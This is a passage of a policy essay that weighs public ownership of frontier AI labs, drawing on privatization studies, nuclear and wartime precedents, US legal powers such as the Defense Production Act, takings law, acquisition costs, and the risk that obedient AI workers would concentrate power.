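A single project could pay American researchers less without losing as many to competitors as a private lab would today, because they would have no other frontier lab in the country to join. They could still move abroad, start a company that builds products on existing models, or retire on the shares they already own.

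## The record of state ownership in other industries

Governments have owned airlines, telephone networks, banks and steelworks, and since the 1980s they have sold many of them to private investors. Economists have used these sales to study how ownership affects a company's performance. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) surveyed this research and concluded that private companies are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones.

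### State-owned and private companies compared

The studies in their survey use quite different designs, and each design has its own weakness.

| What researchers compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 23 international airlines with different owners, 1973–83 | Full private ownership raised productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year; a partial sale made little difference | One industry, old data |
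| About 200 companies, in the three years before and after governments sold shares in them | Profits rose from 8.6% to 12.6% of sales, and sales per employee rose by about a fifth | Governments chose which companies to sell |
| 12 large companies, against an estimate of how they would have done without a sale | Society gained in 11 cases, by an average of 26% of the company's earlier sales | Depends on the estimate |
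| 17 US companies whose German or Japanese shareholders lost their shares to the government in the Second World War | No significant difference from private companies | Comparison data for only five of them |

The airline gap is small each year, but after ten years the private airline would produce 17% to 22% more from the same staff and planes.

The biggest difficulty in comparing state-owned and privatized companies is selection. Suppose a government owns two telephone companies, one with a profit margin of 10% and the other with a margin of 2%. It sells the more profitable one because investors want it. A researcher who compares them later will find that the private company's margin is 8 percentage points higher, even if the sale changed nothing. Comparing a company with its own past avoids this error but introduces others, since governments often let in competitors at about the same time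 as they sell.

Frydman and colleagues dealt with selection bias better than most researchers. They studied 506 mid-sized manufacturers in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, and compared those sold early with those sold later. Private ownership still helped, mainly by raising revenue rather than cutting costs, but only when outsiders bought the company.

Selection bias would also distort any judgment of a nationalized AI lab. If the state took over labs that investors had abandoned, as Schneier and Sanders propose, later losses would be weak evidence of poor public management, because the labs would have been losing money anyway.

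The wartime seizures come closer to a fair test because the US government took the shares based on who owned them, not on how the companies were performing. It held between 35% and 100% of the stock for up to 23 years. Kole and Mulherin studied the companies and thought competition had forced them to stay efficient. The government was also a passive owner that planned to sell. These results are encouraging for a public fund that holds shares in several competing labs, but they are very limited evidence about a state monopoly.

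Profits can rise without making society better off. When Mexico sold 218 state companies, output rose by 54% and employment fell by half. La Porta and López-de-Silanes attributed 64% of the improvement in profits to higher productivity, 31% to money that had gone to the laid-off workers, and 5% to higher prices. After Britain broke up and sold its electricity generating board, costs fell by a lasting 5% a year, but producers and shareholders gained more than the total benefit, while consumers and the government lost.

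Some governments improved their companies without selling them. In January 1990 Poland freed prices, let in foreign competitors and made clear that it wouldn't bail out state factories. Most state manufacturers improved over the next three years. But Nellis (2021), in *Whatever Happened to Privatization?*, found that the World Bank's attempts elsewhere to fix state companies without changing their ownership produced modest results that mostly didn't last.

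Later research is also more cautious about privatization. *Privatisation in developing countries* (Estrin and Pelletier, 2018) concluded that private ownership doesn't bring gains automatically, and that good regulation has to be in place first. *What Happens When the State Is Bossing around Markets?* (Sanchez-Navarro, 2024) compared companies in 16 European countries from 2011 to 2020, counting a company as state-owned if the state held at least 10% of it. State-owned companies were less productive and less profitable than private ones, and the profit gap was widest in ordinary competitive industries. Companies with both state and private owners could do better than those the state owned outright, which conflicts with the airline study and is mildly encouraging for a plan like Sanders's 50% stake. State-owned companies also kept more of their staff during the first year of the Covid pandemic,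 which may count as a success if they are meant to protect jobs.

Ruth Aguilera and colleagues pooled 193 studies from 131 countries and found that state companies had better financial results under right-leaning governments, according to Esade's *The impact of political ideology on state-owned enterprises performance*. A public AI lab might therefore perform differently after an election, even with the same staff and chips.

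For AI, innovation probably matters more than any of these measures, but there is little evidence on it. *Privatization of SOEs and its innovation performance* (2024) used data on patent quality in China and found that state companies generally became less innovative after privatization. This gives some reason to doubt that state ownership always stifles new ideas, but Chinese manufacturers are very different from frontier AI labs.

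### Does the state take fewer risks?

Most of these studies measure profit and productivity, while much of the case for public ownership of AI is about safety. The evidence on safety is somewhat unfavorable to state ownership.

Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared how well public and private facilities in the US complied with the same environmental laws. Their data covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break clean-air rules and 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones.

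Regulators were also less likely to penalize public facilities. A fine on a city hospital falls on taxpayers rather than private owners, and the city can ask friendly politicians to get the rule relaxed. However, Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, suggested that managers of public facilities may respond more strongly to enforcement for non-financial reasons. Still, a government that owned a frontier lab would need a regulator willing to punish another part of the government.

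Arctic exploration is an odd but useful comparison because it was dangerous work at the limits of existing know-how. Jonathan Karpoff, whose study Megginson and Netter include, compared 35 government expeditions with 57 private ones between 1818 and 1909. The private expeditions made most of the major discoveries and lost fewer ships and men, even after Karpoff allowed for their goals and their leaders' experience. Britain's Royal Navy lost both ships and all 129 men of John Franklin's 1845 expedition. The comparison is limited because an AI company can put strangers at risk, while private explorers risked their own lives.

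The record in nuclear power is similarly mixed. About half of all commercial US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved afterwards. The sellers were mostly private companies, so this isn't a test of state ownership, but it shows that a stronger profit motive need not make a dangerous plant less safe. A reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown, so its owner has a good reason to maintain it.

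*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected problems in this kind of data and found much smaller effects, which disappeared when the analysis left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman also warned in a 2014 article for LSE that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that reactors need strict regulation whoever owns them. AI has the same measurement problem, and a company's interest in keeping its service running doesn't give it a reason to protect outsiders.

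### Why nuclear fuel became public property, then private

Nuclear material is the closest precedent for state ownership of a dangerous new technology. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the federal government the owner of all fissionable material in the United States, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bomb programme from the Army. The stated purpose was "to assure the common defense and security". The United States was then the only country with the bomb, and Congress hoped that ownership and secrecy would keep it that way for a while.

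By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs and were building reactors to generate electricity. The Eisenhower administration wanted American industry to develop nuclear power too, preferably with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. Companies also feared that an accident would ruin them, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability at $560 million and had the government cover most of that sum.

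Ten years later the government gave up its monopoly on owning the fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Lyndon Johnson called the requirement of government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Private ownership also spared the government from financing fuel for more and more reactors. Congress removed its earlier finding that federal ownership was essential to defence, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. But the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) kept the government's power to regulate the material, and owners needed a licence.

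The state kept control for decades after it stopped insisting on ownership, and it kept the weapons as well. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) predicts that AI will divide similarly into a commercial industry and a classified national security track, and that governments will bring the technology under their authority as they have other strategic technologies. The nuclear history supports the prediction about authority, but it is a poor argument for permanent public ownership of the whole industry.

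We also cannot assume that licensing would work as well for AI. An inspector can find out that plutonium is missing by weighing it, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the copying.

### What happened when the government sold USEC

The government kept the plants that enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, slightly for reactor fuel and much more for bombs. In 1993 a new state company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), took over the business. Before its sale, USEC had 88% of the American market and 40% of the world market, according to Euromoney's *Market Monitor*.

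The government's uranium enrichment technology was old. European competitors used centrifuges, which need about 90% less electricity. As Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* recounts, consultants told the government in 1990 that private owners would do better. The contractors who ran the plants got their costs back whatever they did, so they had no reason to improve. The government sold USEC, its enrichment company, in a share offering in July 1998.

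USEC also had a job that no ordinary company would want. Under a deal between Washington and Moscow, it was to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian nuclear warheads over twenty years and sell it as reactor fuel. This kept bomb material away from terrorists and hostile states, but every shipment reduced USEC's profit because it could make fuel in its own plants for less than it paid Russia, according to The Nation's *Insider Enrichment*.

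In 1999 USEC considered giving up its role in the deal unless the government paid it $200 million, but in December it decided to stay without the payment. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported that USEC acknowledged its national security duties but prioritized profit and its shareholders. President Clinton had set up a committee of senior officials to oversee the company, but GAO found the monitoring inadequate (Government Executive, 2001).

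The modernization that was supposed to justify the sale never came. Eleven months after the sale, USEC dropped its laser enrichment project. Nuclear Engineering International attributed this to falling prices and demand and soaring power costs. USEC stopped enriching uranium at its Ohio plant, which left one ageing plant in Kentucky as the only domestic supplier. That plant stopped enriching in 2013, and USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. The only commercial enrichment plant left in the United States belonged to Urenco, which was two-thirds owned by the British and Dutch governments.

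Private ownership was only partly to blame. USEC inherited its outdated plants from the state, and the Russian deal did reach its full 500 tonnes in 2013. The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* argues that the conflict of interest began while the government still owned USEC, when officials who wanted to raise the company's sale price worked against the Russian deal. A public AI fund that planned to sell its shares could have the same conflict.

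The USEC case does support not giving an unprofitable security task to a profit-seeking company unless somebody pays the company to do it. If the government wanted an AI lab to spend a year fixing hospital software before selling a new model, the lab's shareholders would want to cut the work short, just as USEC's shareholders had reason to dislike the Russian shipments.

### Federal and private airport screeners

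Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, U.S. airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. Pay was low, and staff turnover averaged 126% a year at 19 large airports. Congress responded in November 2001 by creating the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which hired federal screeners for nearly every commercial airport.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model suggests keeping airport screening public, because alertness is hard to write into a contract. A contract can specify how many people stand at a checkpoint but not how closely they look at a bag after thousands of others that day. Most screeners never encounter a terrorist, so an airline that hired careless screeners would rarely find out.

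The contractors were a weak point, but so were the federal rules, which at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches. Even a careful screener would have let such knives through.

Congress left private screening contractors in place at five airports as a test, and from 2004 other airports could apply to use them. For years, this didn't give researchers a good comparison. GAO's 2004 review, *Aviation Security*, found little data on how well either private or federal screeners detected threats, and the contractors had little freedom to do things differently. TSA's own study, released in 2008, estimated that private screening cost about 17% more than federal screening. According to SecurityInfoWatch, the study left out some of the costs of federal staff, including workers' compensation and part of their pensions. Once TSA added the missing costs, the difference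 fell to 3%.

GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) compared the performance of private and government airport screeners and found mixed results. TSA tests screeners by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens. Defense Daily reported that airports with private screeners beat the average for airports of their type on this test in about half the instances. That is roughly what one would expect if the employer made no difference.

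The comparison between federal and private airport screeners is narrow, because both follow the same TSA procedures and the law requires contractors to match federal pay. It doesn't show how badly a contractor would do if it could cut wages and training, which is what worried Congress in 2001. But it suggests that the government can get much the same security from contractors if it sets the pay and procedures itself.

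Public control didn't guarantee good screening either. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got fake weapons and explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

TSA also decided whether private competitors could replace its own staff. In 2011 it turned down six airports because they hadn't shown that private screening would bring a "clear and substantial advantage". The equivalent in AI would be a state lab that licenses private labs.

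### How the Manhattan Project divided the work

In the Manhattan Project, the Army owned the bomb plants, paid for them and set the goal, while companies and universities did most of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI often imagine the government doing everything itself.

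In the Manhattan Project, the Army reimbursed contractors for their costs because nobody could estimate them in advance. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, made the decisions that nobody could have written into a contract beforehand. The Energy Department still hires a contractor to run Oak Ridge, and a government AI project could likewise pay OpenAI or Anthropic a fee to run the research.

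The Manhattan Project pursued plutonium alongside three ways of enriching uranium, and it ended the war with two kinds of bomb. That is some reassurance for anyone who fears that a single AI project would drop all but one approach, although Groves could pay for several because money was hardly a limit.

The Manhattan Project had an unusually clear goal. The bomb had to explode with enormous force and fit inside an aeroplane, and the test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945 showed that the design worked. The only customer was the US military, which didn't much care about the price. An AI lab has millions of customers who want it to do different things, and no single test could show that it had finished, let alone that its AI was safe. The government also had no atomic bomb industry to take over in 1942, whereas the AI labs already have products, investors and long-term leases.

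A clear goal can also sustain a project after the original reason for it has disappeared. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, but the project continued. This supports Davidson and Hadshar's worry that a project meant to beat China might be hard to pause.

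Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies, including the Manhattan Project framing now common in Washington, are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wanted to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race leaves less time for that.

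Gibbons also compared who makes the decisions about nuclear weapons and AI. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model. A missile does its damage within the hour, while a model does harm later, when people misuse it. Gibbons found the analogy useful on this point because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. That danger is an argument against leaving the decision to a chief executive, but it applies equally to a state project that answers only to the president.

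### When public ownership works

Public ownership has done well under some fairly specific conditions, and AI meets only some of them.

| Condition | Evidence | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The state company has rivals and can't count on a bailout | Seized wartime companies, Polish factories | Yes, if private labs stay in business and the budget limit is believable |
| A test can show whether it has succeeded | Manhattan Project | For some tasks, such as fixing software flaws, but not for AI safety in general |
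| The state is the main customer | Manhattan Project | No |
| The public needs something that reduces profit | USEC's purchases from Russia | Yes, when safety means delaying or withholding a model |
| The owner keeps up with new technology | Uranium enrichment plants, where the US government fell behind | Doubtful, because AI changes much faster than enrichment did |
| An outside body can punish it | Water utilities and power plants, where regulators went easy on public owners | Not unless Congress creates one |

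The first and fourth conditions are hard to combine. A state lab with private rivals has a reason to stay efficient, but if it withholds a dangerous model, a rival may release a similar one. A state monopoly can withhold the model for as long as foreign developers lack it, but it loses the pressure from domestic rivals that kept the seized wartime companies efficient. A public lab alongside private ones would need rules that bind them all, and a monopoly would need another way to tell when it was falling behind.

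## Legal powers and the cost of taking over a company

No US law gives the president a general power to take over a private company. Existing laws let the government have its orders for goods filled first, block exports, freeze foreign-owned property and choose its suppliers. Some of these powers could change how an AI lab behaves within days, but none would make the government its owner. The president would need the owners' consent or an act of Congress to take ownership, and the government would normally have to pay for the company.

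### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) comes closest to a takeover power. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026), the law professor Dan Farber joked that a truly socialist president should read it carefully. Senator Phil Gramm once called the act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" (quoted in Forever Wars, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*).

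The Defense Production Act's main tool is the priority order. The government can make a company accept an order needed for national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. If the Pentagon needed a lab's model during a cyberattack and the lab was short of chips, the lab's other customers, such as banks and software firms, would have to wait. The government pays for what it orders, and a manager who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. To control how a product is distributed throughout the civilian market, the president must first find that the product is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship.

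It is much less clear whether a priority order can change the product. When the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, wrote that the answer depended on what the government was demanding. An order for an existing model is like an order for trucks that a factory already makes. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards is more like an order for a truck the factory has never built. The DPA's regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't normally supply, or from a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a ban on autonomous weapons is one of those terms, and the Pentagon could reply that the exception covers only terms like price and payment.

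The DPA also lets the government lend to companies, subsidize them and buy their products. But the fund for this can normally carry over only $750 million a year, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI is worth. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million generally need an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The law doesn't mention buying shares. Lawfare reported that Senator Jack Reed pointed this out at a hearing on the Pentagon's shareholdings, and that the official responsible couldn't say when the department would provide its legal justification. In June 2026 a Senate defence panel proposed limits on such stakes and a board to oversee them (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

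Finally, the DPA gives rival companies a defence against antitrust suits if they coordinate by following a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. AI labs could use one to share security research or perhaps to slow their training together. The president must first find that conditions may threaten national defence. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that President Trump made a finding in those words in a June 2026 memorandum to the defence secretary. No lab would have to join, so an agreement is useful only if the labs already want to cooperate.

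Congress renewed the DPA in 2026 without changing these powers. Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30. A stopgap budget law moved the date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026), and the president signed it on September 2 (GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). If the Act lapses, as it did for some weeks in late 2025, agencies can't issue new contracts with priority ratings, though existing ones continue (Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). The section on voluntary agreements doesn't expire.

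A bill to rewrite the Defense Production Act passed a House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April. It would extend the Act to 2031, set conditions on buying shares, and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The limit on priority orders might not restrain a president much, because presidents often declare national emergencies and dozens are in force at any time. By mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version of the bill.

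### Emergencies, exports, secrecy and contracts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president respond to a foreign threat by blocking transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use it to freeze a foreign fund's shares in an AI lab or stop the lab from dealing with certain customers abroad. But freezing property doesn't transfer it to the government. The Act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners involved. It gives the president no power to take over an American company from its American shareholders.

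Export controls take effect quickly and can restrict work inside a lab as well as sales abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so a strict rule could keep many of a lab's own researchers away from its newest model. This helps explain how the government could stop Fable 5 in June. But the government can't use export law to make a company hand over a model, build a different one or share its profits, and the law doesn't cover information that the company has already published.

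Secrecy law has an even larger gap. Under the executive order on classified information, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A lab's private research doesn't qualify unless the lab does the work for the government. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials keep a private invention secret, but it works through the patent office, so a lab that never applies for a patent can mostly ignore it. Nuclear weapons design information is an exception, because the law restricts it no matter who produces it.

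Procurement gives the government power over companies that want its money. It can write conditions into a contract, and it turned grants it had not yet paid out into shares in Intel. A company that doesn't need the money can refuse, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that refusing can be expensive.

Congress can go much further than any of these laws. It could require a licence to train a frontier model, override Anthropic's charter or authorize the government to take over a lab. Any such law would need a majority in both houses, and the Constitution would still protect the owners.

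### The steel mills case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons and ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed and ran the mills for the government. In June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was illegal.

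Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress, and that neither authorized Truman's seizure. The DPA then included a procedure for requisitioning property, but the government hadn't used it and called it "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and added a test that judges still use. Under it, a president's power is strongest with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes.

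A president who seized an AI lab today would have less law to rely on than Truman did, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The president's lawyers could argue that Congress didn't forbid seizures by letting the power expire, and that a model about to cause a disaster is more urgent than a strike. Judges might accept this for a seizure lasting a few days, say to disconnect a dangerous system. They would be less likely to accept it for permanent ownership, since the president would have had time to ask Congress.

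Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out that the Trump administration has avoided this problem by taking stakes with the companies' consent. It is harder to believe that a company consented freely when the government is also deciding whether it may release its product.

Even a lab that won in court might not get back everything it had lost. The steel companies recovered their mills, but officials who seized a lab could copy its model weights in an afternoon, and a judge who ordered the lab returned could not be sure they had deleted every copy.

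A takeover authorized by Congress can be quite ordinary. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law. Congress then set the rent at the railways' average operating income over three years, and the owners got them back in March 1920. An AI lab with no profits would get nothing under that formula, so Congress would have to value it another way.

### What the owners would be owed

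Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property for public use "without just compensation". That usually means market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The government can take the property first and pay later. But it can't announce a takeover, wait for the share price to fall and then pay the lower price, because courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the taking.

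Taking only part of a business, or taking it for a limited time, can also require payment. The Army occupied a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the building. In 1984 the Court held that trade secrets can be property too. A government that copied only a lab's model weights might therefore owe the lab a lot of money. An ordinary safety rule usually requires no payment, even if it makes a company less valuable.

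Anthropic is the obvious company to price because its shares trade publicly. It sold them at $83 each in November, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, making the company worth about $1.75 trillion. *Fortune* reported that the shares were about 45% above the offer price on December 4, which would make the company worth about $2.17 trillion. Buyers of whole companies often pay around 30% more than the market price to persuade shareholders to sell, though the government might not have to in a compulsory purchase. The last column assumes federal spending of $7.4 trillion a year, roughly what the Congressional Budget Office projected for 2026.

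| | At market price | With a 30% premium | Share of yearly federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic, December 2026 | $2.17 trillion | $2.82 trillion | 29% to 38% |
| Just over half of its shares, December 2026 | $1.09 trillion | $1.41 trillion | 15% to 19% |
| All of Anthropic, February 2026 | $0.38 trillion | $0.49 trillion | 5% to 7% |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the main defence spending bill for 2027 at $1.07 trillion. Even at the market price, buying all of Anthropic would cost about as much as two years of that spending. The February figure uses the $380 billion valuation in Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). The price rose almost sixfold in ten months. A government that waits until a lab is clearly powerful enough to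 justify a takeover will probably pay much more for it.

The comparison with yearly spending makes the purchase look worse than it is, because the government would own a valuable company afterwards. If it borrowed $2.82 trillion at 4.5%, it would pay $127 billion a year in interest and receive Anthropic's profits. But those profits would have to reach $127 billion a year to cover the interest, which would be harder if the government held back dangerous models.

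Buying just over half of the shares wouldn't give the government control, because of the founders' special share and the trust that elects most of the board. Buying that many shares on the stock market would also be hard, because the November offering covered only about 5% of the company. The government would have to negotiate with large holders such as Amazon and Google.

Congress could instead take over the special voting rights and leave the ordinary shares alone. A share with no claim on profits has no obvious market price, so a court would have to estimate what control of a $2 trillion company is worth. If the court settled on 1% of the company's value, the government would owe about $22 billion. Control would then cost far less than ownership, but the ordinary shareholders might sue if the new controllers gave up profits for safety.

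### Would a tax in shares survive in court?

A tax costs the government nothing to impose, which is a large part of the Sanders bill's appeal. Taxes aren't normally takings, because if they were, the government would have to repay all the money it collected. But it's unclear whether a court would treat a compulsory transfer of shares as a tax.

The Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* suggests that the government might have to pay for shares it takes under the bill. A federal programme to support raisin prices required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year. The Court held that this was a taking and that the growers were entitled to payment. Taking half of a company's shares seems similar. Defenders of the bill could answer that the raisin programme wasn't a tax, and that AI companies would issue new shares while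 existing shareholders kept theirs, but the existing shares would still lose about half their value.

Letting companies pay in cash would make the levy look more like a tax, but few could raise half their value in cash. If a court ruled that the levy was a taking, the government would owe the market value of the shares and the public would gain nothing.

The levy could also fail as a tax. The Constitution requires "direct" taxes, other than income taxes, to be divided among the states by population, and taxes on owning property are generally considered direct. A $7 trillion levy could not work in practice under this rule, because Wyoming, with about 590,000 people, would have to supply around $12 billion of it whether or not it had any AI companies.

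Supporters would call it an excise (a tax on an activity), which doesn't have to be divided this way. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporations' profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But that tax took 1% of income, while this one would take half of the ownership. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court deliberately left open whether Congress can tax wealth or gains that people haven't yet cashed in. A yearly tax on AI revenue would be much safer legally than a one-time transfer of half the shares, even if it eventually raised as much.

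### Buying a company that is failing

A government can get control much more cheaply when a company is about to collapse. In September 2008 the insurer AIG couldn't meet its obligations on guarantees it had sold for mortgage investments. The Federal Reserve offered to lend it up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9% stake. The government eventually promised about $182 billion in total support. By the end of 2012 it had sold its shares and made nearly $23 billion in profit on the rescue.

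A large AIG shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the shares. But the judge awarded no damages, because the shareholders would probably have lost everything in bankruptcy without the loan. An appeals court threw out the case in 2017, ruling that the claim belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders. The government therefore got its stake cheaply, but the courts never fully settled whether it had the legal power to take it.

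The rescue of Fannie Mae, which buys and guarantees home loans, had a clearer legal basis. Congress passed a law in July 2008 that let a regulator take charge of the company, and the regulator did so in September. The Treasury promised up to $100 billion in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. Fannie Mae eventually drew about $120 billion and paid back more than that in dividends. It was still under government control in 2025, more than 16 years after the emergency takeover.

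The Federal Reserve couldn't make an AI lab a loan like the one it made to AIG, because in 2010 Congress limited the Fed's emergency lending to programmes open to many borrowers. The government could bid for a bankrupt lab's assets, but Congress would have to provide the money.

Schneier and Sanders would wait for this kind of failure. In their August essay, they argue that free competitors are already hurting the AI business, and that customers are weakening it further by learning to use fewer tokens. If investors gave up on OpenAI and Anthropic, they write, the government should "catch the companies as they fall" and turn them into public laboratories. These would train only on properly licensed data, take no money from advertisers to promote brands, and aim to make AI useful rather than to replace people with AGI. They also consider returning OpenAI to its nonprofit roots or moving both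 companies' research into universities, but prefer public ownership because the public would then control the products too.

Waiting for a crash would solve most of the compensation problem. Shareholders whose shares are nearly worthless are owed almost nothing, so the government could legally refuse them a golden parachute. But the crash might have to be very deep. If Anthropic lost 90% of its December value, buying it would still cost about $217 billion, more than the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on all research and development. The government would probably also have to deal with the lab's lenders and fund its losses, and it would still face the free competitors that had ruined the business. Anthropic's shares have instead risen since the essay came out.

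Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies without waiting for a crash, and proposes using the DPA to do it. The November column that suggested $20 and bus fare treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. Ackerman therefore sees control of AI as a question of sovereignty and thinks its owners deserve nothing. Some readers took the column for a bailout plan, and one pointed to France, which paid large sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. France's Constitutional Council had blocked the first version of the nationalization law, partly because it paid the owners too little.

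The legal obstacles to Ackerman's plan are severe. The Defense Production Act has not allowed the government to seize companies since 1953, and even before then it required fair payment. If Congress passed a new law that paid Anthropic's shareholders $20, they could sue for the rest of the company's value, $2.17 trillion. Removing their right to fair payment would take a constitutional amendment or a very different Supreme Court, though people who think the companies gained their wealth illegitimately may find that right outrageous.

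### What the money wouldn't buy

The government can buy a lab's shares, but it can't force the employees to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The takeover would also make many employees rich enough to leave.

After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, treats the risk of losing staff as central to the question, along with tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. A government that took over a lab and lost its best researchers would still have the current model, but it might not be able to build the next one, and the people who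 could might already be working for a rival.

Much of the equipment an AI company uses belongs to other companies. Anthropic runs Claude largely on chips that it rents from Amazon and Google, so buying Anthropic would make the government their customer. The contracts might let Amazon and Google renegotiate after a change of owner. A priority order under the Defense Production Act could probably make them keep supplying computing power, since the Act covers services as well as goods. The government would still have to pay for it, and other customers would get less. To own the chips and buildings as well, the government would have to buy data centres from Amazon and Google or spend years building new ones.

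## Holding a government owner to account

Anyone who has tried to seize power illegally has needed other people to guard the parliament, arrest opponents and keep the government's offices running, and those people could refuse. If AI workers did these jobs, a ruler would depend on far fewer people. If the state also owned the AI, no private supplier could refuse either. This is the concentration-of-power objection to public ownership. Safer models and better security wouldn't remove the danger, because it comes from the people who give the AI its orders.

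### Why rulers need other people

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to reject it, 190 to 0, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed robots that followed every order promptly might have reached the chamber before the vote.

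In an invented example, a plot needs 100 people in key posts, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.6%. If AI workers that never refuse take over 90 of the posts, it rises to 60%. The exact figures mean little, because real plots can survive a few refusals and people tend to refuse together once somebody has started. But the example shows that a country can lose much of its protection against such plots without any change in the law.

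A refusal can matter even when it doesn't stop the order. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon told the attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor. The departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. If an AI worker had carried out the order, there would have been no departures to cause an outcry.

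Taxpayers also check a government's power, but more slowly. A government funded mainly by taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep people educated, employed and willing to pay. That reason would weaken if the government relied instead on the earnings of its own AI workers, as some governments rely on oil. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was one long before it found oil. This part of the objection also applies to private ownership, since a government could become just as independent of its citizens by taxing private AI companies.

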